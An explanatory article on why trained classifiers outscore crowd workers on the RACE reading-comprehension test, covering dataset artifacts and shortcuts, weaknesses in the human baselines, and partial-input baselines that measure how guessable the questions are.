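# How trained classifiers beat human readers on multiple-choice reading tests, and what zero-shot testing changes

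## Multiple-choice reading tests and two ways a model can take them

A multiple-choice reading test gives a passage, a question about it and a few possible answers, called options. One option is right, and the wrong ones are called distractors. Teachers have long used such tests on pupils. Researchers who build language models (programs that learn to process and produce text from very large amounts of it) adopted them because a computer can mark them and because people's scores on the same questions are available for comparison. With four options, random guessing scores about 25%.

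Model scores on RACE, one of these tests, rose quickly. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced it, reported a best model score of 44.1%. Within about three years, a model with 3.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in *Megatron-LM* (2019) answered 89.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 73.3% for paid online workers on a sample of the questions. Whether this means the model reads better than the workers depends partly on whether it had trained on tens of thousands of questions from the same source or was given only an instruction.

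### One question about Mina's sister

Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, use an item from RACE++, an enlarged version of RACE, as their example. Its passage consists of nine short sentences about what some friends wear. Sue likes red clothes and often has on a red skirt and red shoes. Mina likes white and is in a white shirt. Then comes the sentence that matters, "Her sister Emma likes to wear a green skirt", and a remark that she looks nice. David and Peter both tend to wear a white cap with black pants. The test-taker has to fill a gap:

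> Mina's sister's name is ____
>
> A) Sue  B) Emma  C) Jenny  D) David

The reader is meant to find the sentence about Emma and work out that "her" refers to Mina. But David is traditionally a man's name, so a test-taker can rule it out without reading the passage, which raises the chance of a lucky guess from one in four to one in three. A test-taker who does look at the passage can find the answer by looking for the word "sister", which appears in only one sentence, next to the correct name.

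Both are shortcuts. A shortcut is any way of reaching the right option without understanding the passage, such as eliminating options, using general knowledge or exploiting a quirk of the test. Crossing out David is only a partial shortcut because it leaves three names.

Many RACE questions are hard to answer by matching words. In one passage that Lai and colleagues print, a girl called Alice hands a letter back to the mailman, explaining that she can't afford the postage, which the receiver paid in those days. Later she admits that she had already learned the news from signs on the envelope. When asked why she handed the letter back, a test-taker who matches words will choose the option about having no money, but the right answer is that she already knew what the letter contained. However, another question on the same passage asks who thought of using stamps, with Sir Rowland Hill among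 the options, and anyone who knows some postal history can answer it without reading the passage.

### Where RACE comes from

Lai and colleagues collected their questions from three free public websites in China, which carry English exams that teachers wrote for pupils aged 12 to 18. They started with 137,918 passages and 519,878 questions. They removed duplicate articles, questions that did not have exactly four options, and everything that relied on an image or a table. They also removed all questions containing the words "underlined" or "paragraph", because plain text loses underlining and paragraph breaks. One website stored its answer keys as pictures, so they ran two text-recognition programs on them and discarded any answer on which the programs disagreed. Less than a fifth of the questions remained after this filtering.

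| | Middle school (ages 12–15) | High school (ages 15–18) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 7,139 | 20,794 | 27,933 |
| Training questions | 25,421 | 62,445 | 87,866 |
| Development questions | 1,436 | 3,451 | 4,887 |
| Test questions | 1,436 | 3,498 | 4,934 |
| Mean passage length (words) | 231 | 353 | 322 |

According to *EMBRACE* (2023), each item is either a full question or a sentence with a gap, like Mina's. The answer options need not appear in the passage, which the makers of RACE considered an advance on earlier tests where the answer was always a phrase to copy out. They also had online workers label 500 questions by the kind of thinking involved. About 59% needed reasoning over one or more sentences, and about 16% needed only word matching. These labels describe how a person solves a question with the passage at hand, so they don't rule out an easier way to find the answer.

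Two years later, *A New Multi-choice Reading Comprehension Dataset for Curriculum Learning* (Liang, Li and Yin, 2019) added questions from Chinese college English exams to RACE to make RACE++. *Multiple-Choice Question Generation* (2022) puts the number of added questions at 14,122, about an eighth of the enlarged set, so a model's score on RACE++ depends mostly on the original RACE questions.

The three-way split in the table is standard practice. Researchers adjust a model on the training questions, choose its settings on the development questions and report its score on the test questions, so that a model cannot score well by memorising answers. But the split doesn't prevent a model from exploiting habits in how the questions were written, because all three parts come from the same websites and the same sort of exam writer. The writer of the Mina item needed three wrong names, took Sue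 and David from the passage, and made up Jenny. If exam writers generally did this, then "a name that the passage never mentions is wrong" would hold across training and test questions alike, and a model could learn the rule from the training questions and use it to score higher on the test questions.

Such a regularity is an artifact, a pattern that comes from how people made a dataset and lets a test-taker predict the right answer without using the skill being tested. The Jenny rule only illustrates the idea, since one item can't establish a pattern. Every artifact allows a shortcut, but a shortcut can also rely on knowledge from outside the dataset. Crossing out David, for example, takes only a knowledge of English names. Usage varies. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole problem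 in terms of unintended correlations in the data, which fits the Jenny rule better than it fits David.

### How a fine-tuned classifier takes the test

The models that first passed the online workers on RACE were fine-tuned classifiers. Each begins as a pretrained encoder, a neural network such as BERT, RoBERTa or ELECTRA that has already trained on a great deal of ordinary text, typically by restoring words that someone has masked. Researchers add one small layer on top and train the whole thing further on RACE's labelled questions. Lin, Zou and Ding (2021), in *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*, set out the usual design, which works like this for the Mina question:

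1. The program joins the passage, the question and *one* option into a single sequence, with a marker at the start and separators between the parts. Four options make four sequences.
2. The encoder processes each sequence and turns it into a list of numbers, the vector $C_j$ for option $j$.
3. A linear layer, which is just a set of weights $W$, reduces each vector to one score: $s_j = W C_j$.
4. A softmax turns the four scores into probabilities that add up to one: $p_j = e^{s_j} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$. The option with the highest probability is the model's answer.

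When the encoder processes the sequence for David, that sequence doesn't include the options Emma, Sue and Jenny. The softmax compares the four options only by their final scores. So this kind of classifier can't compare the options with one another in any detail, but it can learn that "David" is a poor answer to a question about a sister, because the question and that option are in the same sequence.

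Training uses the answer key to compute a loss for each question, $L = -\ln p_{\text{right}}$, which is large when the model gives the right option a low probability and close to zero when that probability is high. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Liusie and colleagues trained a 340-million-parameter ELECTRA model this way, adjusting all its weights over two passes through the RACE++ training questions.

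At the start of training, the model scores the four options in the Mina item about equally, so each has a probability of about 0.25 and the loss is about $\ln 4$, or 1.39. If the weights then shift so that David's probability drops to nearly zero while the other three names stay level, each of those three has a probability of about a third and the loss is about $\ln 3$, or 1.10. This drop is about a fifth of the possible improvement on this question, and it doesn't depend on the passage. To reduce the loss much further, for example to 0.03 by giving Emma a probability of 0.97, the model needs some connection between the passage and the name.

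### What training can and cannot teach

The answer key shows which option is correct but not why, and the loss doesn't depend on how the model chose its answer. Training therefore strengthens the model's reliance on any feature of the input that helps separate right options from wrong ones. Exam writers' habits can lower the loss as much as comprehension of the passage if they predict the correct answers equally well.

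Trained models tend to learn easy features first. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with pairs of questions that differ only in whether a shortcut works. One pair asks when Luther graduated. In the hard version, the passage gives two dates, 1501 for entering university and 1506 for his master's degree. The easy version keeps only the sentence with 1506, so a model can answer by finding the only date. BERT reached a score of 90% on its training questions after 250 steps when trained on easy versions of this type, compared with 350 steps on the hard versions. It also needed only 96 units of its final layer to score 91% on the easy versions, compared with 384 on the hard ones. These models pick a phrase out of the passage instead of choosing among given answers, so the result applies to RACE only by analogy.

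Training on a mix of easy and hard versions hurt performance on the hard ones. BiDAF, an older and simpler model, scored 69% on hard test questions after training on hard ones alone, but 55% when nine in ten of its training questions were easy versions. The paper's tentative explanation is that once the model has learned the shortcut, too few questions remain unsolved to make it learn anything harder. The loss formula is consistent with this. Each question pushes up its right option's score with strength $1 - p_{\text{right}}$, where $p_{\text{right}}$ is the probability the model gives that option. Once a shortcut has raised that probability to 0.97, the push is only 0.03, so the model learns little more from the question.

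Pretraining, the earlier stage on ordinary text, teaches other things, such as what a sister is, which names are usually men's, and who invented the postage stamp. It can't teach the habits of Chinese exam writers unless their exams were in the text, but it does leave biases of its own. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuned models consistently give high scores to certain options, even on questions those options have nothing to do with. The twenty people they tested did not do this. Models without fine-tuning also had strong preferences, but these were unrelated to those of the fine-tuned models. Lin and colleagues infer that fine-tuning overrides the old biases and brings in new ones. The claim that it brings in new biases seems well supported. It is less certain that it overrides biases from pretraining, because the linear layer on top has no pretrained weights, and an untrained classifier's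 preferences may come partly from that layer's initial weights.

### Zero-shot use, and writing the answer

A general language model can take the test without this training. The prompt contains the passage, the question, the options and a request for the answer, and the model responds using the weights it already has. This is zero-shot use, meaning that neither the training nor the prompt includes labelled examples from the test. Few-shot use adds a few solved examples to the prompt but still changes no weights. Because the model isn't trained on RACE's labels, it can't learn the Jenny rule from RACE's training questions. The exception is contamination, where the pretraining text included copies of the test, which is possible because RACE's questions came from public websites.

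Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, ran 20 models on RACE in this way. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 92.31% on the high-school questions and 94.71% on the middle-school ones. The fine-tuned model in *Megatron-LM* scored 88.6% and 91.8%, so fine-tuning is no longer necessary for scores this high.

Whether a model is tested zero-shot is a separate question from whether it writes out an answer or attaches a score to each option, though people often confuse the two. In Khan and colleagues' evaluation, the models are tested zero-shot and write a reply, and a program looks for the answer letter in it. In *UnifiedQA*, Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter model on eight question sets, including RACE, had it write its answers as text, and matched each answer to the closest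 option. The Kazakh language models in *SozKZ* (2026) take a reading test zero-shot without writing anything. The evaluation computes how probable each option's full text is under the model, adjusts for length and takes the highest.

| | Scores the options | Writes an answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned on the test's own questions** | *Megatron-LM*, Liusie and colleagues | Khashabi and colleagues |
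| **Zero-shot** | *SozKZ* | Khan and colleagues |

The rows matter for artifacts because only models in the top row train on the test's labels. The columns matter less than they may seem to, because Khashabi and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both show the model the options before it writes, so the model can still eliminate David as before. Having the model write a free-form answer without seeing the options is a stricter test. Whether a model is zero-shot also depends on the test. Khashabi and colleagues' model is fine-tuned on RACE and zero-shot on the twelve other question sets they tried it on without further training, although it had already trained on many RACE questions by then.

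### Why a higher score need not mean better reading

Suppose a test-taker reads well enough to answer a share $r$ of the questions and guesses on the rest with success rate $g$. The score is then $r + (1-r)g$. Blind guessing gives a $g$ of 0.25, so the online workers' 73.3% corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.64. A model can guess better than that. When Liusie and colleagues trained their classifier on RACE++ a second time with the passages removed, it scored 57.3%, compared with 85.0% with the passages. With a $g$ of 0.573, a model would match the workers' 73.3% by reading successfully on only about 37% of the questions.

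This estimate is rough because it applies a RACE++ figure to RACE and treats guessing and reading as independent. Questions that are easy to guess are probably also easy to read, which would push the 37% up. The workers can cross out David too, so their own $g$ is above 0.25 and their $r$ is below 0.64. By the same calculation, even a model with a $g$ of 0.573 needs an $r$ of about 0.75 to score 89.5%, so guessing alone can't produce that score and the models shouldn't be dismissed altogether. But guessing can put a model ahead of people who read just as well or better.

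## Checking what the human score measures

Guessing can inflate a model's score, but the human score it is compared with can also mislead. Published human figures for RACE range from 73.3% to 94.5%, and some of them are not scores that anyone achieved. Whether a model is "above human" on this test depends on which figure a paper uses for the comparison.

### Where the 73.3% and the 94.5% come from

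The 73.3% came from the same exercise as the reasoning labels described earlier. Lai and colleagues put 50 middle-school and 50 high-school passages, with five questions each, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do small tasks. Two workers answered each question and sorted it into one of five reasoning types. They earned $0.70 for a middle-school passage and $1.00 for a high-school one. To earn $10 an hour on high-school passages, a worker would have had six minutes to read about 350 words, answer five questions and classify them.

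These workers scored 85.1% on middle-school questions and 69.4% on high-school ones. Their overall score of 73.3% is a weighted average in which high-school questions count for about three quarters. But those questions make up only 71% of the test set, and with that weight the average is 74.0%. The 0.7-point difference matters because one claim to have passed human performance depended on a smaller margin.

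Lai and colleagues doubted their own human score because they could not be sure that every worker had read the long high-school passages carefully. So they checked questions by hand and marked each one valid if it was unambiguous and had a correct answer. They found 94.5% of the questions valid and called this the ceiling for human performance. No one took the test to produce that figure, which assumes a reader who gets every valid question right and every invalid one wrong.

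### Later estimates

In *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) checked both numbers on 648 questions from the RACE test set. They recruited people on Prolific, another crowd-work site, dropped anyone who missed either of two easy practice questions, and paid a bonus for each right answer. These workers scored 74.8%, close to the reweighted 74.0%. The crowd figure was therefore reproducible, and the screening and bonuses made little difference to it.

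A separate group judged whether each question had one correct answer, several or none. For 18.3% of the questions, all three judges agreed that there was no single correct answer. That is more than three times the 5.5% that Lai and colleagues found. The problem was more common in high-school questions (22.5%) than in middle-school ones (8.0%).

Berzak and colleagues used these judgments to calculate a new ceiling of 88.8%. A valid question counts as 1 and an invalid one as $1/k$, where $k$ is the average number of options that the judges accepted. A judge who accepted none counts as having accepted all four. Since the valid questions contribute 81.7 points, the invalid ones must average $7.1/18.3$, or about 0.39. A perfect reader choosing at random among the defensible options would therefore match the answer key on about two in five invalid questions.

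This ceiling is a rough estimate and could be too low or too high. It could be too low because three hurried judges may reject a sound question whose answer takes some inference. Exams also usually ask for the *best* answer, and an experienced test-taker can often tell which of two defensible options the examiner had in mind. But the rule counts a question as sound even if two of the three judges rejected it, which could make the estimate too high. GPT-4o's zero-shot scores suggest that the estimate is too low for high-school questions, where the model beat the estimated ceiling of 86.4% by about six points. That result could also be due to contamination, meaning that the model saw the test questions during training. On middle-school questions, it scored almost exactly the estimated 94.7%.

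Berzak and colleagues also tested twelve students in a laboratory, where they could be surer that people were paying attention. Each student answered 36 questions, half of them from RACE, and the group scored 84.7% on the RACE half. The same students scored 95.3% on OneStopQA, a question set the researchers wrote themselves, which supports their view that people lose more points on RACE to faulty questions than to difficulty. But the 84.7% comes from only about 216 answers, so it is uncertain by about five points either way, a range that includes the 88.8% ceiling.

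Strong readers can also score lower. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, gave 800 high-school questions from RACE's test set to Chinese university students with good English, with 25 students answering each question. The students scored 77.9%. They had at most two minutes per passage, saw the options only after they had finished reading, and earned a smaller bonus the longer they read. They spent an average of 42 seconds on a passage, reading at nearly twice the normal speed for native speakers. The experiment tested fast reading under constraints that classifiers don't face.

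| | Middle school | High school | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, Lai and colleagues | 85.1% | 69.4% | 73.3% |
| Crowd workers, Berzak and colleagues | 85.8% | 70.3% | 74.8% |
| Timed university students, Zou and colleagues | – | 77.9% | – |
| Students in a laboratory, Berzak and colleagues | 90.7% | 82.2% | 84.7% |
| Ceiling from crowd judgments, Berzak and colleagues | 94.7% | 86.4% | 88.8% |
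| Ceiling from the authors' own check, Lai and colleagues | 95.4% | 94.2% | 94.5% |

The table leaves out the 90% score that Lin and colleagues got from twenty people, because those people answered only ten unaltered questions. None of the studies tested the Chinese pupils for whom teachers wrote the exams.

### One classifier against the human figures

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained encoder, and it scored 84.6% on the RACE test set. This is eleven points above the original crowd workers, level with the laboratory students, four points below the 88.8% ceiling and ten below the 94.5% ceiling. Depending on which human score it used, a paper could accurately describe the model as better than humans, equal to them or well below them.

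It is also partly luck that RoBERTa-large is level with the students on RACE, because the model scores above or below their 84.7% depending on who trained it. Berzak and colleagues got 82.9% from theirs, and *RoBERTa* (2019), which introduced the model, reported 83.2%. The copy used in *Field-testing items using artificial intelligence* (2023) scored 85.2%.

The split by school level is more informative. In *RoBERTa*, the model scored 86.5% on middle-school questions, about one point above both groups of crowd workers and four below the laboratory students. On high-school questions it scored 81.3%, eleven or twelve points above the crowd workers. Nearly all of its lead over the crowd workers therefore comes from the high-school questions, which have the longest passages and the most faults, and which give workers paid by the passage the most reason to skim.

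### How classifiers passed the crowd workers

In 2017, the two neural models that Lai and colleagues tried scored 43.3% and 44.1%, and a simple word-matching program scored 32.2%. Scores rose slowly until pretraining arrived. Among the results that Ran, Li and colleagues collected in *Option Comparison Network for Multiple-choice Reading Comprehension* (2019), the best single model without pretraining scored 50.4%, OpenAI's first GPT 59.0% and BERT-large 71.0%.

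Ran and colleagues added a step to the usual BERT classifier that compares the options with one another word by word, then reprocesses the passage using the results. This step added only 0.7 points in their smaller model, while replacing BERT with ELMo, an older pretrained model, cut the score from 66.8% to 47.2%. An ensemble of their larger models, which pools the predictions of several trained models, scored 73.5%, and they announced it as the first model to surpass the Mechanical Turk workers.

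The margin was 0.2 points, or about ten questions out of 4,934, and the workers' score is uncertain by at least three points either way. If the workers' score is weighted by the test set's mix of questions, as the model's is, they are ahead again with 74.0%. The winning model was an ensemble, which pools the answers of several models, while the workers' score was an average of individuals. The ensemble also scored lower than the workers on middle-school questions, with 78.4% against 85.1%. The paper says that the single model beat the workers too, but in its results that model scored 71.7% overall and was ahead only on high-school questions, by 0.2 points.

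Later models made the dispute over this margin irrelevant. RoBERTa scored 83.2% in July 2019, and by that September Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, had reached 89.4%, above the 88.8% ceiling. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension with Single-choice Decision and Transfer Learning*, trained a model to judge separately whether each option was right or wrong. This let them add training examples from other question sets and from the web, where they collected more examples than RACE provides. Their single model scored 90.7% and their ensemble 91.4%.

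If 18.3% of the whole test set is faulty, the ensemble must have matched the key on at least 53% of the faulty questions, even if it answered every sound question correctly. A perfect reader should match the key on about 39% of them. Either the crowd judges rejected too many good questions, or the ensemble predicted the key better than the passages alone would allow, and the published scores are not enough to tell which.

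### How a faulty key can favour the model

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports errors in the answer keys of other tests of natural language understanding (NLU). In one item, the passage says shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, the question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the key marks "true" as correct. A person who understands the passage would answer "false" and lose the point. If such errors follow a pattern, a fine-tuned classifier may get the point, because it can learn that pattern like any other artifact.

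Image recognition offers some evidence for this. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared 34 models on mislabelled images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where the labels could be corrected. When scored against the corrected labels, smaller models tended to beat larger ones. A likely reason is that the larger models had learned the labellers' mistakes along with the categories. Nobody has shown this for RACE by correcting its labels, though its training and test labels also come from the same source.

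### Other weaknesses in human baselines

Other tests have problems similar to RACE's. Declerck and colleagues examined SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tests, and found that on almost every test people had answered only a small sample of the questions that the models answered (3% on one test). Some of the human scores were averages over individuals and others were majority votes, which can hide individual mistakes. Where researchers disclosed pay, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and many papers left out how many people took part or what their background was. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence for superhuman language ability, but that nobody could claim the opposite without properly run comparisons.

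Reading in a second language may lower human scores on a test written for learners of English, but perhaps less than one would expect. Zou and colleagues gave 96 of their questions to native English speakers, who were about as accurate as the Chinese students but read much faster, at 506 words a minute against 298. Reading in a second language therefore seems to slow proficient readers more than it reduces their accuracy. It could still reduce accuracy under a tight deadline, or among weaker readers, who would have failed the language screen these students passed.

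The date when models appear to match humans can shift by years depending on which people are tested. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes how researchers announced in 2015 that a model had surpassed humans on ImageNet, using a human error rate of 5.1%. A later study found that only models from 2020 matched the strongest human labeller. When that study kept only 590 object classes out of the 1,000 categories, the best person made errors on less than 1% of images and beat every model. Removing the dog categories alone brought the best person's error below 1.3%, which suggests that much of the apparent human weakness came from not knowing dog breeds.

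Reporting has not improved much since. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests that ask questions about images. Of the 49 that gave a human baseline, only one stated how long people had to answer.

### What to ask of a human comparison

The first question is which people the claim is about. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education, which suits a comparison between a model and the general public. A claim that a model reads as well as a careful reader should be tested against careful readers, so Declerck and colleagues ask for proper training and better pay. The crowd workers on RACE are not a good match for either the general public or careful readers.

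The people and the model should answer the same questions, or at least the same mix of easy and hard ones. A single model should be compared with individual readers, and an ensemble with a majority vote of readers. The report should also give the number of readers and the uncertainty in their score. For Ran and colleagues, that information would have been enough reason to withdraw the headline claim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the number of participants, the conditions under which they worked and any important difference from the model's test, all of which would be useful for reading tests too.

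*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people the same instructions and solved examples as the model. This is hard to do for fine-tuned classifiers. A classifier trained on RACE has had nearly 88,000 solved examples, while the Prolific workers had two practice questions.

Researchers should also check the answer key by having several careful readers judge each question without seeing it. They should then score both the people and the model on the full set and on only the questions that pass. If the model's lead shrinks when the faulty questions are removed, part of that lead came from agreeing with the key where the passage did not support it. Publishing each reader's answers, as Declerck and colleagues recommend, would let others repeat the calculation with a stricter or looser rule for what counts as faulty.

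## Training a model with the passage or the question removed

Even a careful human baseline doesn't show how a model reaches its answers. To measure how well a test can be answered without all of its text, researchers use a partial-input baseline, a model that gets only part of each item. If a classifier scores far above chance without seeing the passages, it must be getting answers from something other than reading them.

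Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure:

1. Decide which part of the input to keep, for example the question and options but not the passage.
2. Cut every training question and every test question down to that part.
3. Train a new model on the cut-down training questions.
4. Score it on the cut-down test questions.

The researcher then compares the result with random guessing and with the same kind of model trained on the full input. For the classifier described earlier, the researcher just has to leave the passage out of each option's sequence, so for the Mina item the model gets only "Mina's sister's name is ____" and one name at a time.

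Deleting the passages only at test time, with a normally trained model, takes less computing than training a new model without them, but the result is hard to interpret. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. If the score changes, the model may have been relying on the passage, or it may be reacting to an unfamiliar kind of input. A model trained without passages has already seen such input, and it learns whatever it can from the question and options.

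In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) brought this check to reading tests. They complained that papers often left out how well a model could do while ignoring the question or the passage. They tested five question sets, not including RACE, and scrambled the unwanted part instead of deleting it. On the names section of the Children's Book Test, where the model fills a gap in the sentence that follows a 20-sentence story, one model scored 74.9% with the full input and 50.6% with only the question. On one of the artificial tasks in bAbI, the scores were 93% with the full input and 91% with only the question. Models did need the passage on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase picked out of it. The score there was 79.1 out of 100 with the full input and 4.0 with only the question.

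Kaushik and Lipton wanted dataset makers, and anyone who later reports better scores on a dataset, to publish these baselines. Without the baselines, readers can't tell whether a new model matches questions to passages better or only guesses better. Kaushik and Lipton also suspected that authors have a reason to leave the baselines out, because they make a new dataset look less impressive.

### RACE with parts missing

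Si, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, ran similar experiments with BERT-large on RACE and four other multiple-choice datasets. They also shuffled the words of the passage into random order, which keeps all the keywords but makes the text unreadable. They altered only the training data and left the test data intact. Their "no passage" model therefore received passages during the test without having been trained to use them, so its score could differ somewhat from that of a standard no-passage baseline.

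The table gives their results for RACE and two of the other sets. DREAM has dialogues from English exams, with three options per question, and MCScript has stories about everyday activities, with two.

| Training data | RACE middle school | RACE high school | DREAM | MCScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 25.0% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Options only | 41.9% | 45.3% | 41.5% | 72.5% |
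| Question and options | 48.1% | 51.5% | 41.9% | 76.8% |
| Passage and options | 57.7% | 57.8% | 62.2% | 84.5% |
| Everything, passage words shuffled | 63.2% | 56.6% | 46.8% | 86.5% |
| Everything, intact | 75.6% | 64.7% | 62.8% | 87.7% |

On high-school questions, where random guessing scores 25%, BERT scored 64.7% after normal training and 51.5% after training without the passages. It therefore kept two thirds of its lead over random guessing without the passages, compared with less than half on middle-school questions. The high-school exams are harder, but their answers are easier to guess without the passages, perhaps because RACE has more than twice as many high-school training questions, which gives a model more chances to learn the question writers' habits. Nearly all of RoBERTa's lead over the crowd workers also came from the high-school questions.

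A model trained on the options alone scored 45.3% on the high-school questions. Always picking the longest option would score only 29.2%, so the model must have learned something less obvious than length. On DREAM, training without the questions lowered BERT's score by less than a point, which suggests that it mostly chose the option that best fitted the dialogue, whatever the question.

Si and colleagues trained BERT on shuffled passages and, in separate tests, misled it with added keywords. They concluded that the model mainly learns which keywords go with right answers and doesn't need correct word order. The claim about keywords is plausible, but the claim about word order is too strong, since shuffling lowered scores by 8 points on high-school questions, 12 on middle-school ones and 16 on DREAM. BERT had also learned a good deal about word order in pretraining, and it could still have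 used some of that knowledge because the test passages were in normal order.

### A stronger model on three question sets

The no-passage score of 57.3% on RACE++, used earlier to estimate how well a model can guess, comes from a larger set of experiments by Liusie and colleagues. Following the standard procedure, they removed the same parts from the training and test questions, and they combined three ELECTRA models for each result. Besides RACE++, they used COSMOS QA, whose questions require common sense as well as reading, and ReClor, a set of graduate-level logical reasoning questions. All three datasets have four options per question.

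| What the model gets | RACE++ | COSMOS QA | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 41.8% | 57.4% | 49.0% |
| Question and options | 57.3% | 68.5% | 51.8% |
| Passage and options | 68.2% | 79.0% | 68.4% |
| Everything | 85.0% | 84.5% | 69.8% |

On all three datasets, a model trained without the passages gets more than half of the questions right. Including the passage raises the score by 28 points on RACE++, 18 on ReClor and 16 on COSMOS QA. By this measure RACE++ is the best reading test of the three, even though a model without the passage scores more than twice the chance level on it.

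The question hardly matters on ReClor. The model loses only 1.4 points without it, and adding it to the options alone raises the score by less than three. On RACE++, adding the question to the options raises the score by about 16 points, as one would expect if the model were using knowledge it already had to answer it. Most people know the answer to "What is Google used mainly for?", but they couldn't tell from the options alone that this was the question.

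These sources of help overlap, though. A model given only the options can use knowledge too, for example when one option is a sensible statement and the other three are absurd. A model also given the question can learn artifacts that link certain question wordings to certain kinds of answer.

### General knowledge or the habits of question writers

Running a trained model on a different test helps show whether it relies on the habits of RACE's exam writers or on general knowledge. Knowing those habits should be of little use on questions that other people wrote for another purpose, while general knowledge should still help.

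Liusie and colleagues took the no-passage model they had trained on RACE++ and tested it on COSMOS QA, where it scored 54.0% without any training on that dataset. They concluded that the model was using a real skill, though not comprehension, and that dataset bias couldn't be the whole explanation. Their options-only results make this more convincing. The options-only model trained on RACE++ scored 21.4% on COSMOS QA, worse than guessing, so what it had learned about the wording of RACE++ options didn't help there. The no-passage model, which saw the question as well as the options, did far better.

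A no-passage model trained on COSMOS QA itself scored 68.5%, 14.5 points more than the transferred one. Some of that gap is probably due to artifacts of COSMOS QA and some to practice with the kind of common sense its questions require, but the scores don't show how much is due to each. On ReClor the RACE++ model scored 34.8% with the question and 34.0% without, so any general knowledge it had helped little with logic problems.

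Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, extended this to two more sets. Their model, trained on RACE++ without the passages, scored 46.1% on DREAM, where chance is 33.3%. The other set, IBM-Debater, has 200 transcribed speeches, and the task is to say whether each speech is for or against a proposition. It is a useful control because the speeches are balanced on each topic, so nobody can tell the side without the speech. The model scored exactly 50% on it, which is chance.

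They also gave a normally trained RACE++ model a growing share of each passage. On the reading sets, its accuracy rose roughly linearly, which suggests that the useful information is spread through the passages. On the debate speeches, it scored 64.5% with the first fifth of the transcript and 65.0% with the whole transcript. This experiment cuts passages only at test time, so Elazar and colleagues' objection applies to it, and the scores with little or no passage are probably too low.

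Professional exam boards try out their questions before using them, so their tests might be harder to guess. In *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2023) took a no-passage model trained on RACE++ and tested it on 448 questions from Cambridge English exams for non-native speakers, at levels from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (the most advanced).

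| Exam level | Questions | Real candidates, average score | Model with the passage | Model without the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 115 | 59.0% | 90.4% | 50.4% |
| B2 | 222 | 60.9% | 73.4% | 48.6% |
| C1 | 72 | 61.3% | 56.9% | 51.4% |
| C2 | 39 | 68.6% | 64.1% | 48.7% |

Without the passage, the model scores around 50% on the Cambridge questions, about ten points below its 59.4% on RACE++. It never trained on Cambridge questions, so it can't have learned habits peculiar to them, although exam writers everywhere may share a few. The no-passage score is almost the same at every level, while the score with the passage falls from B1 to C1. The researchers take this as a sign that the advanced exams are harder because of the reading they demand.

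At B1, a model without the passages came close to a real exam score, less than nine points below the average of the candidates, who had them. This doesn't mean that the candidates weren't reading, because they were still learning English, while the model could draw on a large amount of English text from pretraining.

### How guessable a single question is

An average over thousands of questions can't tell an exam writer which ones to fix. For that, Liusie and colleagues use the no-passage model's probabilities for the options, which show how far it has narrowed the choice. They first calculate the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

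$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

and then turn it into an *effective number of options*, $N = 2^H$. If all four options have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 2 bits and $N$ is 4, so the model has learned nothing about the answer. If one option has a probability of 1, the entropy is 0 and $N$ is 1.

Suppose a model gives the four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first option contributes $0.7 \times 0.515 = 0.360$ bits and each of the others $0.1 \times 3.322 = 0.332$, for a total of 1.357 bits, so $N = 2^{1.357}$, or about 2.6. The model is about as uncertain as it would be with 2.6 equally likely options. In the Mina item, $N$ is exactly 3 for a model that gives David a probability of 0 and the other three names equal probabilities.

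The measure works only if the model's probabilities match its accuracy. ELECTRA was slightly overconfident. Its top probability averaged about five percentage points above its accuracy, which would make questions look more guessable than they are. Liusie and colleagues corrected this by dividing all the option scores by a constant before the softmax, which changes the model's confidence but not which option it picks.

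On RACE++, the no-passage model's $N$ was close to 1 for many questions, and it got most of those right. For others $N$ was between 2 and 3, which means the model could rule out one or two weak distractors. The questions it was surest of included one asking whom the charity Make-A-Wish helps (sick children, with famous actors among the distractors) and one asking what "seasick" means. Another asked which word is closest in meaning to "scorched" in line 6, which anyone who knows the word can answer without reading the passage.

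A second measure compares the two models. The *mutual information* of the passage is the amount by which the passage reduces the uncertainty:

$$I = H(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, options}) - H(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, options, passage})$$

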